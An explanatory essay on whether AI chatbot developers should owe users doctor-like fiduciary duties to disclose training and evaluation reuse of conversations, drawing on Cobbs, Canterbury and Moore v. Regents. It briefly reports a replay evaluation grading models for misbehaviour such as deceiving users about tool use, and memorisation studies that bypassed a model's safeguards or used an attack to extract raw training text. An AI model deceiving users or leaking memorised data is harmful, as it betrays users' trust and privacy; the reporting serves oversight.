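# Doctors' duty to disclose research interests as a model for AI developers' reuse of user conversations

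## What is a fiduciary disclosure duty, and what counts as secondary use?

In American medical law, a doctor must tell a patient certain facts, mostly about the treatment and its risks, before the patient can validly agree to treatment. Since the California case *Moore v. Regents* (1990), some courts have also required doctors to disclose their own plans to do research on the patient's tissue. Companies that build AI chatbots also receive intimate information from people who want help, and many reuse it to train and evaluate new models. Some legal scholars argue that these companies should owe their users duties like a doctor's. They draw on medical law, privacy law and the law of fiduciaries, who are people or firms that must serve another person's interests because that person has to rely on them.

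For example, a woman who has felt tired for two months gets a blood test with two values out of range. She opens a consumer chatbot, describes her symptoms, pastes in the lab report and asks what the numbers mean. The chatbot answers, and she closes the window. Some months later, the developer uses the transcript both as one of many training examples for its next model and as a test case to check how that model behaves before release.

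OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, some of them about lab results. The company tells users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it trains on their ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out.

The test case has a real counterpart. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays old conversations to new models. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users whose settings allowed model improvement, and software removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving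 the user about tool use. When the real frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more after release, the replay had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. The researchers excluded conversations with file attachments, so the woman's conversation would have been left out if she had uploaded her lab report as a file, but not if she had pasted in the text.

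### Secondary use

Secondary use is the use of information or tissue for a purpose other than the one for which the person provided it. The woman shared her lab report to find out what it meant. The developer serves that purpose when it runs the text through its model to write a reply, or keeps it in her chat history so that she can come back to it. Training a later model on the transcript or replaying it in a test serves a different purpose, so both are secondary uses. They are still secondary uses if the developer first removes her name, because that lowers the risk to her but doesn't change what the developer wants the text for. The same is true if the aim is good, such as catching a badly behaved model.

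Checking for abuse is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* lists answering the user, preventing fraud and misuse, and improving its models as separate purposes. Screening is literally a secondary use too, since the woman did not paste in her lab report to have it screened for fraud. It is still better to treat it separately from training and testing. Screening concerns the particular conversation or account being checked, and a developer could hardly run an open service without it. Training and testing serve future products, and the developer can answer her question without them, which is why it can offer her a setting to turn them off.

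Primary and secondary use are harder to tell apart when a developer reuses conversations flagged by its own checks. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had changed its default so that it may train on conversations unless the user opts out. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic may process conversations flagged for safety review. If a reviewer reads a flagged conversation to decide whether to close the account, that is an abuse check. Training a model on it to recognise similar conversations is a secondary use, even though the purpose is protective.

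### Fiduciaries and what they owe

In most dealings between strangers, each side looks after its own interests. The law professor Maxwell Mehlman, in *Why Physicians Are Fiduciaries for Their Patients* (2015), explains why courts treat some relationships as fiduciary instead. When one party knows far more than the other, or holds power over them, the weaker party can protect itself only by monitoring the stronger, which is expensive. A patient who distrusted her doctor would have to spend money she needs for treatment on second opinions. Courts avoid this waste by requiring the stronger party to further the weaker party's interests, and a stronger party that fails to do so may owe restitution and punitive damages.

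Doctors, lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries by status, meaning that they owe fiduciary duties because of their role. A patient does not have to prove that she placed special trust in her particular doctor. Mehlman quotes courts in about forty states on whether doctors are fiduciaries, and most of them explicitly call the doctor-patient relationship fiduciary. He also argues at length against treatises, scholars and judges who he thinks are wrong on this question.

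Other relationships become fiduciary because of their particular facts. A Delaware court held in 1915, in a passage Mehlman quotes, that there is "no fixed test" and that the category includes everyone in "any relation of trust and confidence". Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, writes in a post for his training company, TeachPrivacy, that courts have never limited fiduciary relationships to a fixed list. He says they consider how much one side trusts the other and how vulnerable that makes it. AI developers are not automatically fiduciaries, so a chatbot user would have to argue that the facts of the relationship make the developer one.

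A fiduciary's duties vary with the relationship, but four recur:

- The duty of care is a duty to do the work competently. A doctor must read the blood test properly.
- The duty of loyalty is a duty not to use the relationship for one's own gain against the other party's interests.
- The duty of confidentiality is a duty not to reveal what one learned in the relationship, or use it for other ends. It can reach outsiders as well: in a 1965 case that Solove cites, a federal court in Ohio held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to break a patient's confidence.
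- The duty of disclosure is a duty to volunteer material facts, which goes beyond the ordinary duty not to lie. A fact is material if it is important enough that a reasonable person would weigh it in the decision at hand.

Of the fiduciary duties, disclosure differs most from market rules. A seller at arm's length must not deceive the buyer but may usually keep quiet. In 1956 an Indiana court said, in another case from Mehlman's collection, that concealment usually takes some active effort, but that between doctor and patient, failing to mention a material fact is enough. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, wrote in 1928 that trustees must meet "something stricter than the morals of the market place". For the woman with the lab report, the market rule means roughly that anything the developer tells her about training must be true. Under the fiduciary rule, the developer would have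 to raise the subject itself before she pastes in the report.

A doctor who tells a patient that her leftover blood will go into a study, and gets her agreement, has met the duty of disclosure, but the duty of loyalty can still prohibit the doctor from going ahead. The ethics council of the American Medical Association states that when a doctor's financial interest conflicts with the duty to a patient, "the conflict must be resolved to the patient's benefit", which requires more than telling her about it.

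The same distinction applies to the chatbot. Suppose the developer trains on the transcript so that its next model reads lab reports better. This would do the woman little harm and may even help her, so she would have a weak complaint of disloyalty, and the dispute would be about whether she knew. If the developer instead studies her worries to build a model that keeps anxious people chatting longer, a frank notice might satisfy a duty of disclosure, but a duty of loyalty might rule the project out. The distinction is not perfect, because in trust law a beneficiary who knows all the facts can often excuse a conflict of interest.

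### Informed consent and the test of materiality

Informed consent is agreement a person gives after learning what a reasonable person would need to know to decide. Two court decisions in 1972 gave the doctrine much of its modern American form. The better known in California is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Cobbs v. Grant*.

Ralph Cobbs entered hospital in August 1964 with a duodenal ulcer. His surgeon, Dudley Grant, explained the operation but none of its inherent risks. The day after Cobbs went home, he felt intense pain. He was bleeding from an artery at the spleen, and Grant removed the spleen. Cobbs then developed another ulcer, had half his stomach removed, and bled again. The spleen is injured in about 5 percent of such operations, even when the surgeon takes every care. A jury awarded Cobbs $23,800 against Grant. The court found too little evidence that Grant had been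 careless in deciding to operate or in operating. It ordered a new trial because nobody could tell whether the jury had relied on that theory or on the missing warnings. It then set out what doctors must disclose.

The court started from four premises. Patients generally know much less about medicine than doctors do. Adults of sound mind have the right to decide what happens to their own bodies. Consent counts only if it is informed. Finally, patients depend on the doctor for the information they need to decide, and in the court's view this "abject dependence" creates an obligation that "transcends arms-length transactions".

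At the time, most courts required doctors to disclose what other doctors customarily disclosed. The California court objected that this left doctors with almost complete discretion. It based the duty on the patient's need instead, so a doctor must disclose whatever is material to the patient's decision.

The test came from *Canterbury v. Spence*, which the federal appeals court in Washington had decided five months earlier, in 1972. Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old with back pain, was paralysed from the waist down after a spinal operation and a fall from his hospital bed. His surgeon, William Spence, had not told him of the risk of paralysis, which Spence testified could follow about one percent of such operations. Spence thought such warnings were bad practice, partly because they might frighten patients away from surgery they needed. The court held that a risk is material when a reasonable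 person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would be likely to give it weight in deciding about the treatment. Even a very small chance of death or serious disablement may be material, and the court left a jury to decide whether one percent was. Canterbury lost at the second trial, according to *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, an obituary from AORN, the operating-room nurses' association.

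This test is objective for both doctor and patient. Neither the doctor's own view of what matters nor a patient's unusual fear that the doctor could not have known about settles the question. Applied to a chatbot, the test would spare the developer from guessing at each user's sensitivities but hold it to what it knows about users in general, and OpenAI knows that a great many of them ask medical questions. The answer could also differ between the two secondary uses. A reasonable person might care a good deal that her lab report helped train a model, and less that it was used once, without her name, in a test that reported only totals.

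The 1972 courts also put limits on the duty, and several of them carry over:

- Doctors need not recite everything. The California court wrote that a "mini-course in medical science is not required", and gave as an example the simple blood sample, whose textbook complications run from bruising to death and which nobody expects a doctor to list. A developer, likewise, would not have to explain how training works.
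- Doctors may stay silent in an emergency, or when the news itself would seriously harm the patient. The D.C. Circuit refused to stretch this to cases where the doctor merely fears that the patient will say no. A developer could not defend its silence on the ground that informed users would switch training off.
- A patient who sues for negligence must show that the undisclosed risk came about and did harm, and that a prudent person who knew of it would have declined. This limit would hurt the chatbot user, who may have no injury to point to when her transcript sits in a training set.

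Broadview Press' *Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies* describes the patient-centred test as a significant minority position in the United States, where professional custom is still the majority rule. A duty based on custom would do little for chatbot users, because developers would in effect set their own standard. *Cobbs* and *Canterbury* are also about the dangers of a treatment, whereas reusing a transcript is an interest of the developer rather than a danger of having a question answered. The duty did not cover a doctor's own interests until *Moore*.

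### Three forms the duty could take

Courts could hold that some chatbot companies are already fiduciaries, based on the facts of their relationship with users. The duty would then exist without new legislation, and Solove thinks judges could develop the common law in this direction with "even a small amount of imagination". But users would have to prove that they trusted and depended on the company, and courts in different states could reach different answers.

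A legislature could instead create a similar duty by statute. Users would no longer have to prove a special relationship, and the legislature could choose which of the four duties to impose, who may enforce them, and whether users must show injury to bring a claim. Either legislatures or courts could adopt proposals to treat technology companies as information fiduciaries, which are businesses that owe such duties because of the personal information they obtain.

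Even without legal force, the medical rule could also serve as a standard for writing notices. A developer that adopted it would work out what a reasonable person would want to know before pasting in a lab report, and would put that in plain words where she would see it first. Solove complains that existing privacy notices are very long and contain little real information, so they could be improved. But a user who received a poor notice would have only the remedies for deception she already had.

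## What do AI developers do with conversations, and what do they tell users?

A user who pastes in a lab report cannot see what happens to it afterward. Outsiders know little more than she could learn from the privacy policies, help pages and in-app notices that developers publish. Two academic surveys compare these documents across companies. Neither included an audit of a company's systems, so both show what developers reserve the right to do, which may be more than they do in practice.

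King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to narrower policies. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected the documents shown at sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using a list of practices based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

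The researchers concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policies do not mention AI training. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot, Nova, that the company may keep interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified". They also found that nearly every company disclosed some of its practices only in secondary documents, and they had to read six of these to learn what OpenAI did with chats.

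In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), the Grenoble law professor Christakis compared policies and screens from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, captured between 1 and 23 February 2026. The comparison left out business accounts, minors and voice conversations, as well as Copilot and Meta AI, which are built into larger products. Two press guides from late September 2026 suggest that the defaults have not changed since. James's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as collecting conversations by default to improve their responses. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) gives the same default for the first five and adds that Meta's rules vary by country.

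For ordinary consumer accounts, the terms are roughly these:

| Chatbot | Training on chats by default? | How a user can stop it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Turn off a switch in the data controls, or use a temporary chat | Christakis, February 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | Turn off a switch in the privacy settings, or use an incognito chat | Christakis, February 2026 |
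| Gemini (Google) | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Turn that setting off and lose saved chats, or use a temporary chat | Christakis, February 2026 |
| Grok (xAI) | Yes | Untick a box in X's settings (grok.com has its own), or use a private chat | Christakis, February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | The policy allows it; the default is unclear | The policy grants an opt-out without a clear path to it | Christakis, February 2026 |
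| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | An opt-out exists | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Meta AI | Yes | No clear route in May 2025; EU users can object | King and colleagues, May 2025; Begeek, September 2026 |
| Nova (Amazon) | Apparently | None found | King and colleagues, May 2025 |

### Storage

The developer receives more than the woman's question. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* of May 2026 lists prompts, uploaded files, any feedback the user gives on a reply, and the user's IP address, browser, device identifiers, general location and times of access. Together with the replies, these make up her interaction data.

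OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons and for model improvement. If the user's settings allowed training, and OpenAI has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the user's account, deleting the chat doesn't remove that copy. A user who deletes a conversation the same evening may therefore keep it out of the training data, but a few months later it may be too late. OpenAI does not tell users when the separation happens.

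AI companies keep conversations for different lengths of time. King and colleagues reported that Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose three or 36 months, while Meta kept information "as long as we need it". Anthropic's retention period depends on whether the user allows their chats to be used for training.

### Filtering and human review

Developers can remove details that link a conversation to a person before using it for training. According to King and colleagues, Microsoft describes this de-identification most specifically, saying that it removes names, phone numbers, device and account identifiers, physical and email addresses and sensitive personal data, and blurs faces in images. Anthropic says in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it uses a combination of tools and automated processes to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". OpenAI tells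 users it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains in these documents what its tools look for or how much they miss. King's team found no statement in the policies of Amazon, Google and Meta on whether the companies de-identify personal data before training.

Such filters work better on forms than on conversations. A program can find a phone number, but the woman may also have mentioned her job, her town, the clinic that took the blood and the illness her mother died of. A reader who knows her might recognise her from those facts alone. Context can also make a sensitive fact more sensitive. King and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a chatbot that they have HIV and how they caught it.

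Human reviewers read some of the conversations. All five developers in Christakis's survey reserve the right to have people review conversations, for purposes such as checking quality, investigating misuse and improving the model. They differ most in how openly they tell users. Google warns Gemini users in bold type not to enter confidential information or "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The others mostly mention review in help pages and policies. None of them routinely tells a user whether a reviewer has read her conversation.

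Developers can also keep reviewed chats after the user deletes her own copy. Google disconnects them from the account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. Anthropic keeps conversations for up to two years if its safety software flags them, and keeps the software's scores, which don't contain the conversation, for up to seven. OpenAI and xAI give no separate retention period for reviewed chats, and DeepSeek gives no clear one.

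Disconnecting a chat from an account does not always hide the user's identity. According to King and colleagues, contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told Business Insider in 2025 that they routinely saw information identifying users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown.

### Training and the feedback buttons

A very large set of numbers, called weights, determines what text a language model produces. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more likely. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, after the model has learned from a very large one.

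A developer could use the woman's conversation in two ways to train later models. It could fine-tune on the text, so that a later model becomes more likely to explain blood tests as this one did. Or it could use her rating, treating the reply as an example to imitate if she clicks thumbs up and to avoid if she clicks thumbs down.

Companies usually describe their uses of conversations as "improving" the model. Christakis separates four activities under that label: training new models, adjusting a model's behaviour after its main training, building classifiers that detect abuse, and general product development. Users typically get one switch for all four. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues criticise this wording as an attempt to make users feel guilty about opting out. They can't show that OpenAI had that motive, but the label does leave out what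 OpenAI gains from the data.

Opting out applies only to future training. Anthropic tells users that it may not affect training already under way or models already trained. ChatGPT users who opt out keep their chat history, but Gemini users have to turn off "Keep Activity", and Google then saves their chats for only up to 72 hours. A Gemini user who wants to return to last week's health conversation therefore has a reason to leave training on.

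An opt-out can also lapse for a single conversation. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or down on one reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If the woman clicked thumbs up on a clear explanation of her results, OpenAI could train on her lab report and every worry she typed in that conversation. Christakis found the same rule at xAI, which mentions it on a help page but not next to the opt-out setting. Google's terms seem to work similarly, since its promise not to train on the chats of users with "Keep Activity" off doesn't apply if they submit feedback. According to *Is my data used for model training*, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation when a user clicks either button. It keeps feedback for five years.

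Temporary chats are a firmer way to keep conversations out of training, because they are separate from the start. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all exclude them from training, although OpenAI still holds them for up to 30 days, and sometimes longer for safety or legal reasons. OpenAI's help pages limit the exclusion to chats "while they remain temporary". Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* describes a private mode that Meta began offering in 2026, in which its servers process a question only to answer it and store nothing. Apple makes a similar promise for requests too demanding to run on the user's own device. A developer can therefore answer a user without keeping the conversation, but it will know less about the user next time.

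### What training can leave behind

Training differs from other reuse because it changes the model. A developer can delete a stored conversation but has no reliable way to remove its influence from the model's weights. That influence is usually tiny and mixed with that of millions of others, but sometimes a model memorises a passage and can reproduce it word for word.

Christakis summarises a 2026 study in which Cooper and colleagues, at Stanford and Yale, prompted commercial models to continue sentences from well-known books. Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* with high accuracy, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of one novel after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Developers have since replaced these models, but the result shows that a chatbot's refusal to recite a text doesn't prove that its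 weights contain no copy.

The woman's lab report is a very different case from these books. The researchers knew how each book began and could use its opening words as a prompt, which a stranger trying to extract her conversation could not do. Some of the extractions also took many attempts. Models memorise repeated text most easily, and a bestseller appears online in many copies and excerpts, while her conversation would appear once unless the developer failed to remove duplicates. However, unusually specific text is also at greater risk, and a lab report with her own wording around it is very specific.

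Developers' own measurements suggest a small risk that models will repeat private information from their training data. Christakis notes that Google tested its Gemini 2 models for memorised text and found no personal information in the passages its method detected. When testers used an attack that makes a model stop responding normally and emit raw text, about 0.2 percent of the output from successful attacks was memorised, and much of that was standard code or web content. Christakis found few public cases of a mainstream chatbot repeating one user's identifiable private chat to another, but no developer in the survey guarantees that it can't happen. Under a duty of disclosure like the one doctors owe patients, this risk would be worth mentioning, though training on conversations affects far more people.

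Users who ask the chatbots themselves get a mixed message. In February 2026, Christakis asked all five how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would reach other users. Each first called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out, removing details or keeping the best ideas to oneself. These answers show what a user may hear, but they are poor evidence of what the companies do, since chatbots can make up facts about their own developers.

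### Evaluation

In an evaluation, the developer gives the model a prompt, then records and grades the reply, without changing the model's weights. Williams and colleagues described one such evaluation, in which OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations. Nobody could extract the woman's lab report from a model that had only answered questions about it during an evaluation.

The test still uses her data. The developer must keep a copy of the conversation for as long as it wants to repeat the test, and if it later trains the model on the replies that failed, the conversation becomes training material. The replay study drew only on users who allowed model improvement, so in practice one OpenAI setting controlled both uses.

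OpenAI tells users much less about testing than about training. *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists ongoing evaluation as a stage of development and says that OpenAI may use different types of information at different stages. The privacy policy's list of purposes includes improving OpenAI's services and conducting research, with training as an example. Neither that list nor the help page about model improvement mentions replaying old conversations to new models, though a user could learn about it from the research paper. The two academic surveys also leave out testing. King and colleagues recorded which data developers train on, and none of Christakis's four kinds of "improvement" is testing.

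Developers do not always need real conversations for tests. For its health models, OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians who help write realistic scenarios and detailed criteria for grading the answers. Such scenarios can show whether a model explains a blood test correctly, but not how often a fault will occur among the questions people really ask, which the replay was meant to measure. The need to measure this is a developer's best argument for reusing conversations for evaluation.

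### Vendors and advertisers

Developers also share some interaction data with other companies. OpenAI lists the kinds of companies that receive personal data, including cloud and hosting firms, customer service, safety and analytics providers, and search and shopping services. It says its service providers act only on its instructions, but it does not name them in the policy or say which can read the text of a chat. Christakis reports that all five developers in the survey promise not to sell user data and considers those promises genuine, but finds that users usually can't tell which vendors see their conversations.

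Advertising is a more recent use. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States for logged-in adults on its Free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. Personalised advertising is on by default, according to Christakis, and if the memory feature is also on, OpenAI uses past chats to select advertisements. Under its privacy policy, advertisers may also send it information about users' purchases to help it measure whether the advertisements work. According to Axios, Meta says it uses conversations with Meta AI to personalise content and advertisements across its services, except conversations about health, politics, religion and certain other sensitive topics. Anthropic tells users in its policy log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, that Claude "remains ad-free".

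Among secondary uses of conversations, advertising raises more serious concerns about the duty of loyalty than training does. A better model may help the woman the next time she asks a question, but an advertisement chosen from her history of health worries mainly serves OpenAI and the advertiser, even if OpenAI notifies her.

### Anthropic's change of default

Until September 2025, Anthropic was the exception among the large US developers. It trained on consumer conversations only if users had explicitly opted in or had sent feedback. In August 2025 it announced new terms, and all six companies in King's survey have trained by default since they took effect. (A footnote in that paper gives the change the wrong way round, as a move to opt-in.)

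Anthropic presented the change as a new choice for users to let the company learn from their conversations, to improve Claude and guard against scams and abuse. New users would choose at sign-up. Existing users would see a pop-up window and, after 8 October (originally 28 September), would have to choose before they could continue using Claude. The announcement did not mention that the switch in the pop-up was on by default. As Christakis explains, users who accepted the terms without changing it had agreed to let Anthropic train on their conversations.

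Anthropic also extended how long it keeps data from users who allow training, from 30 days to five years. It announced this under a separate heading and explained that longer storage would help it develop models and improve safety. Christakis objects that linking the two makes it hard to agree to one without the other, and recommends that companies separate the choices. The new terms cover new conversations and the whole of any old conversation that the user resumes. If the user deletes a conversation, Anthropic will not use it in future training or keep it for the five years.

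This disclosure was more prominent than a change to a policy page that few people read. Every active user had to look at a screen about training before continuing, and Christakis counts it among the more visible opt-outs in the survey. Its weakness was that the default suited the company. Users had to make a selection, but anyone who clicked through quickly accepted the default. The announcement also described the benefits as safer and more capable models for all users and did not mention Anthropic's commercial interest in those models.

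### Business accounts

The woman's question would be treated differently if an employer paid for her account. Anthropic's new terms did not apply to its products for businesses, governments and schools, or to firms that build on Claude through its API. OpenAI does not train on business customers' inputs and outputs by default. An organisation's account owner can choose to share feedback, evaluation data or fine-tuning data, and sharing of the last two is off until the owner turns it on. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which businesses get by default the protection that consumers have to request.

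This contrast weakens any claim that running a chatbot technically requires training on customers' conversations. The business account may not be better for the woman, though. OpenAI warns that administrators of a business account may be able to read its content, so her employer could see her lab report even though it is kept out of training.

### Health conversations

OpenAI's promises about health data changed twice within a year. In January 2026 it opened a separate space in ChatGPT for health questions and promised, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), not to train its foundation models on conversations there. Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT would suggest moving to this space when a user raised a health question elsewhere. But OpenAI reported in July that, among people with access, more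 than 70 percent of health conversations took place outside that space.

OpenAI therefore let US users connect their medical records and use them anywhere in ChatGPT. It promised not to train on connected records or on any conversation that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting". For someone who pasted in a lab report without connecting any records, like the woman in the example, the ordinary setting still determined whether OpenAI could train on the conversation.

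On 19 November 2026, OpenAI updated its Health Privacy Notice. It still does not train on synced records, but it may now use conversations that refer to them, and content derived from them, to improve its models if the user's settings allow it, as they do by default. OpenAI says this is to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". If a user asks about her connected blood test and ChatGPT repeats the values in its reply, OpenAI may train on the conversation containing those values, though not on the record itself. Similarly, Anthropic does not train on raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, but may train on material that a user copies into a chat.

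OpenAI assured users who connected their records in August that their setting made no difference, but three months later it did. The notice contains no rule about conversations from before the change. OpenAI promises to publish new versions on the same page and says it "may" also email or notify users about material changes.

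## What did Moore v. Regents require a doctor to disclose?

A doctor's duty to disclose their own interests comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). All seven justices agreed that a doctor who asks a patient to consent to a procedure must first disclose any research or financial interest that may affect the doctor's medical judgment. The court voted five to two against letting the patient sue as the owner of the cells the doctor had used.

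### The facts as Moore alleged them

The case reached the justices before trial. The defendants had filed demurrers, which are objections that a claim fails in law even if the facts it alleges are true. The justices therefore had to assume that John Moore's factual allegations were true, and they decided only whether he would have a claim if he could prove them. The account of what the doctor knew, planned and said is Moore's, and it had not been tested against evidence.

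Moore went to the medical center of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) on 5 October 1976, soon after learning that he had hairy-cell leukemia, a rare blood cancer. David Golde, his doctor there, took large amounts of blood and bone marrow and confirmed the diagnosis. Three days later Golde told Moore that he had reason to fear for his life and needed his spleen removed to slow the disease. Moore signed a consent form. Before the operation, Golde and a university researcher, Shirley Quan, arranged to take parts of the spleen to a separate research unit, and Golde gave written instructions on 18 and 19 October. The research had no connection with Moore's care, and neither of them told him about it. Surgeons removed the spleen on 20 October.

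Moore returned to UCLA from Seattle several times between November 1976 and September 1983 because Golde had told him that the visits were necessary for his health and that the procedures had to be done there, under Golde's direction. On each visit Golde took more samples, including blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. The defendants told Moore that they were doing academic research, but when he asked whether his blood had commercial value, they repeatedly said it had none and discouraged him from asking.

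The cells were valuable because they overproduced certain lymphokines, proteins that regulate the immune system. The surplus helped scientists find the genes for those proteins, which they could then copy to make the proteins in large quantities. By August 1979 Golde had developed some of Moore's white blood cells into a cell line, a culture that can reproduce indefinitely. The university applied for a patent on the cell line on 30 January 1981 and received it on 20 March 1984, with Golde and Quan as the inventors. Under university policy, they would share any royalties with the university.

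Golde also made an agreement with Genetics Institute, a biotechnology firm, which hired him as a paid consultant and gave him rights to 75,000 of its shares at one cent each. The firm agreed to pay Golde and the university at least $330,000 over three years, including part of his salary, for exclusive access to the research and materials. When the drug company Sandoz joined the agreement in June 1982, the payments rose by $110,000. Moore also cited industry forecasts of a $3.01 billion market by 1990 for a whole range of lymphokines. Giuffrida's (1991) law review note on the case, *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, incorrectly gives this figure as the alleged value of Moore's cell line.

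Giuffrida also describes a consent form from September 1983 that let Moore grant or refuse the university any rights he might have in a cell line or product made from his blood or bone marrow. Moore signed a consent form that month without knowing that the research had commercial value, although the university had applied for its patent more than two years earlier. A patient in that position can grant or refuse rights, but he doesn't know the fact that would make the choice matter to him.

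Moore sued in September 1984, after he learned of the patent, according to his Los Angeles Times obituary, *John Moore, 56; Sued to Share Profits From His Cells*. He brought thirteen claims against Golde, Quan, the two companies and the Regents, who run the university. The claims included conversion, lack of informed consent, breach of fiduciary duty, fraud and unjust enrichment. The trial court considered only conversion, found that claim defective, and dismissed the other claims because they built on the same allegations. An appeal court then ruled that Moore could sue for conversion, and the defendants took the case to the Supreme Court.

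### How the court reached the duty

The court's argument has five steps:

1. An adult of sound mind has the right to decide whether to accept medical treatment.
2. Consent to treatment is effective only if it is informed, so the doctor must disclose whatever is material to the decision.
3. Doctors decide what to recommend by weighing the benefits to the patient against the burdens. A doctor who also wants the patient's tissue for research may be tempted to order a procedure that is useful to science but does little or nothing for the patient.
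4. A reasonable patient would want to know about that possibility before agreeing.
5. The interest is therefore material, and the doctor must disclose it.

In *Moore*, the court took the patient's right to decide and the doctor's duty to inform from *Cobbs v. Grant*, the 1972 decision on undisclosed surgical risks, and extended that duty to the doctor's conflicts of interest. It acknowledged that informed-consent cases are usually about medical risks, but reasoned that the duty depends on what the patient needs to know, which can include facts about the doctor.

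The court also pointed to two California statutes that already required similar disclosures. One prohibits doctors from referring patients to an organisation in which they have a significant financial interest unless they first disclose that interest in writing. The other requires a doctor who plans a medical experiment on a patient to name the sponsor or funder. Both support the court's view that patients care about such interests, though each covers a much narrower situation than the new rule.

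The court was concerned with the possibility that an outside interest had influenced the doctor's recommendation, "consciously or unconsciously", so a patient does not have to show that the advice was bad. A doctor who sincerely believes that research plans made no difference may still have to disclose them. This makes sense because patients can rarely find out what influenced their doctor, and the doctor may not know either.

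The court required a doctor to disclose, before a procedure, "personal interests unrelated to the patient's health, whether research or economic", that may affect medical judgment. A patient can sue a doctor who fails to do so for breach of fiduciary duty or for acting without informed consent. The court still allowed doctors to do research on their own patients. No law prohibited it, and the justices thought medical progress often depended on it.

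Golde argued that research on cells that have already left the body cannot affect the patient's medical interests. The court accepted this for a doctor who had no research plans when recommending the procedure that removed the cells. But a doctor who already has such plans may take them into account in the recommendation, which the patient acts on before the research begins.

The justices acknowledged that learning about a doctor's research might distract patients from their own health, but answered that patients, not doctors, decide where their interests lie. Giuffrida goes further and imagines a patient who shops around for the best financial terms while the disease gets worse. She gives no example of a patient who did this. Moore would have had little time to try, since his operation came twelve days after Golde recommended it.

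### A medical reason for the procedure is no defence

The Supreme Court rejected the trial court's view that Moore had to allege that his operation had no therapeutic purpose. It accepted that the operation had one, because the university's patent application showed that Moore's spleen was grossly enlarged and that he improved after its removal. But Golde could still have had a second motive, and a reasonable patient would want to know about it even if the advice was right.

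The later visits were different because Moore alleged that Golde took those samples for research while telling him they were for his health. In note 8, the court said this was the danger it had described, that a doctor might order procedures with little or no benefit to the patient. If Moore could prove it, he would have a case that Golde gave him bad advice and also failed to disclose his research interest.

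Partial disclosure can also fall short. Golde had told Moore about the research but described it as purely academic. According to Moore, that was false by May 1979 at the latest, when Golde began looking into a patent, yet Golde kept taking samples until 1983. A patient might be glad to help science but hesitate if he knew his doctor stood to profit. The court treated the hidden financial interest as enough for a claim, so a doctor who has mentioned research must also disclose a financial stake that develops later, at least before asking the patient to undergo another procedure.

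### What the duty leaves out

A doctor must disclose only the interests he has when he asks for consent. Moore could not sue over the first blood tests, on 5 October 1976, because he had not alleged that anyone yet knew his cells were valuable or planned to exploit them. He could sue over the operation fifteen days later, because by then Golde had arranged to collect the spleen. Justice Allen Broussard, who agreed with the majority about disclosure but not about conversion, noted that researchers usually discover the value of donated tissue months or years after its removal. The rule therefore does not cover a common kind of secondary use, in which a hospital keeps a specimen and a scientist later finds a use for it. It fits planned reuse better, such as when an AI developer trains on conversations by default.

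Trivial interests are also exempt. In note 9 the court wrote that a research interest might play such a small part in recommending a medically justified procedure that it would not be material, and compared such interests to the remote risks that doctors need not mention. The court added in the same note that the exception for upsetting news does not let a doctor with a conflict of interest keep quiet on the ground that the patient might refuse to take part in research.

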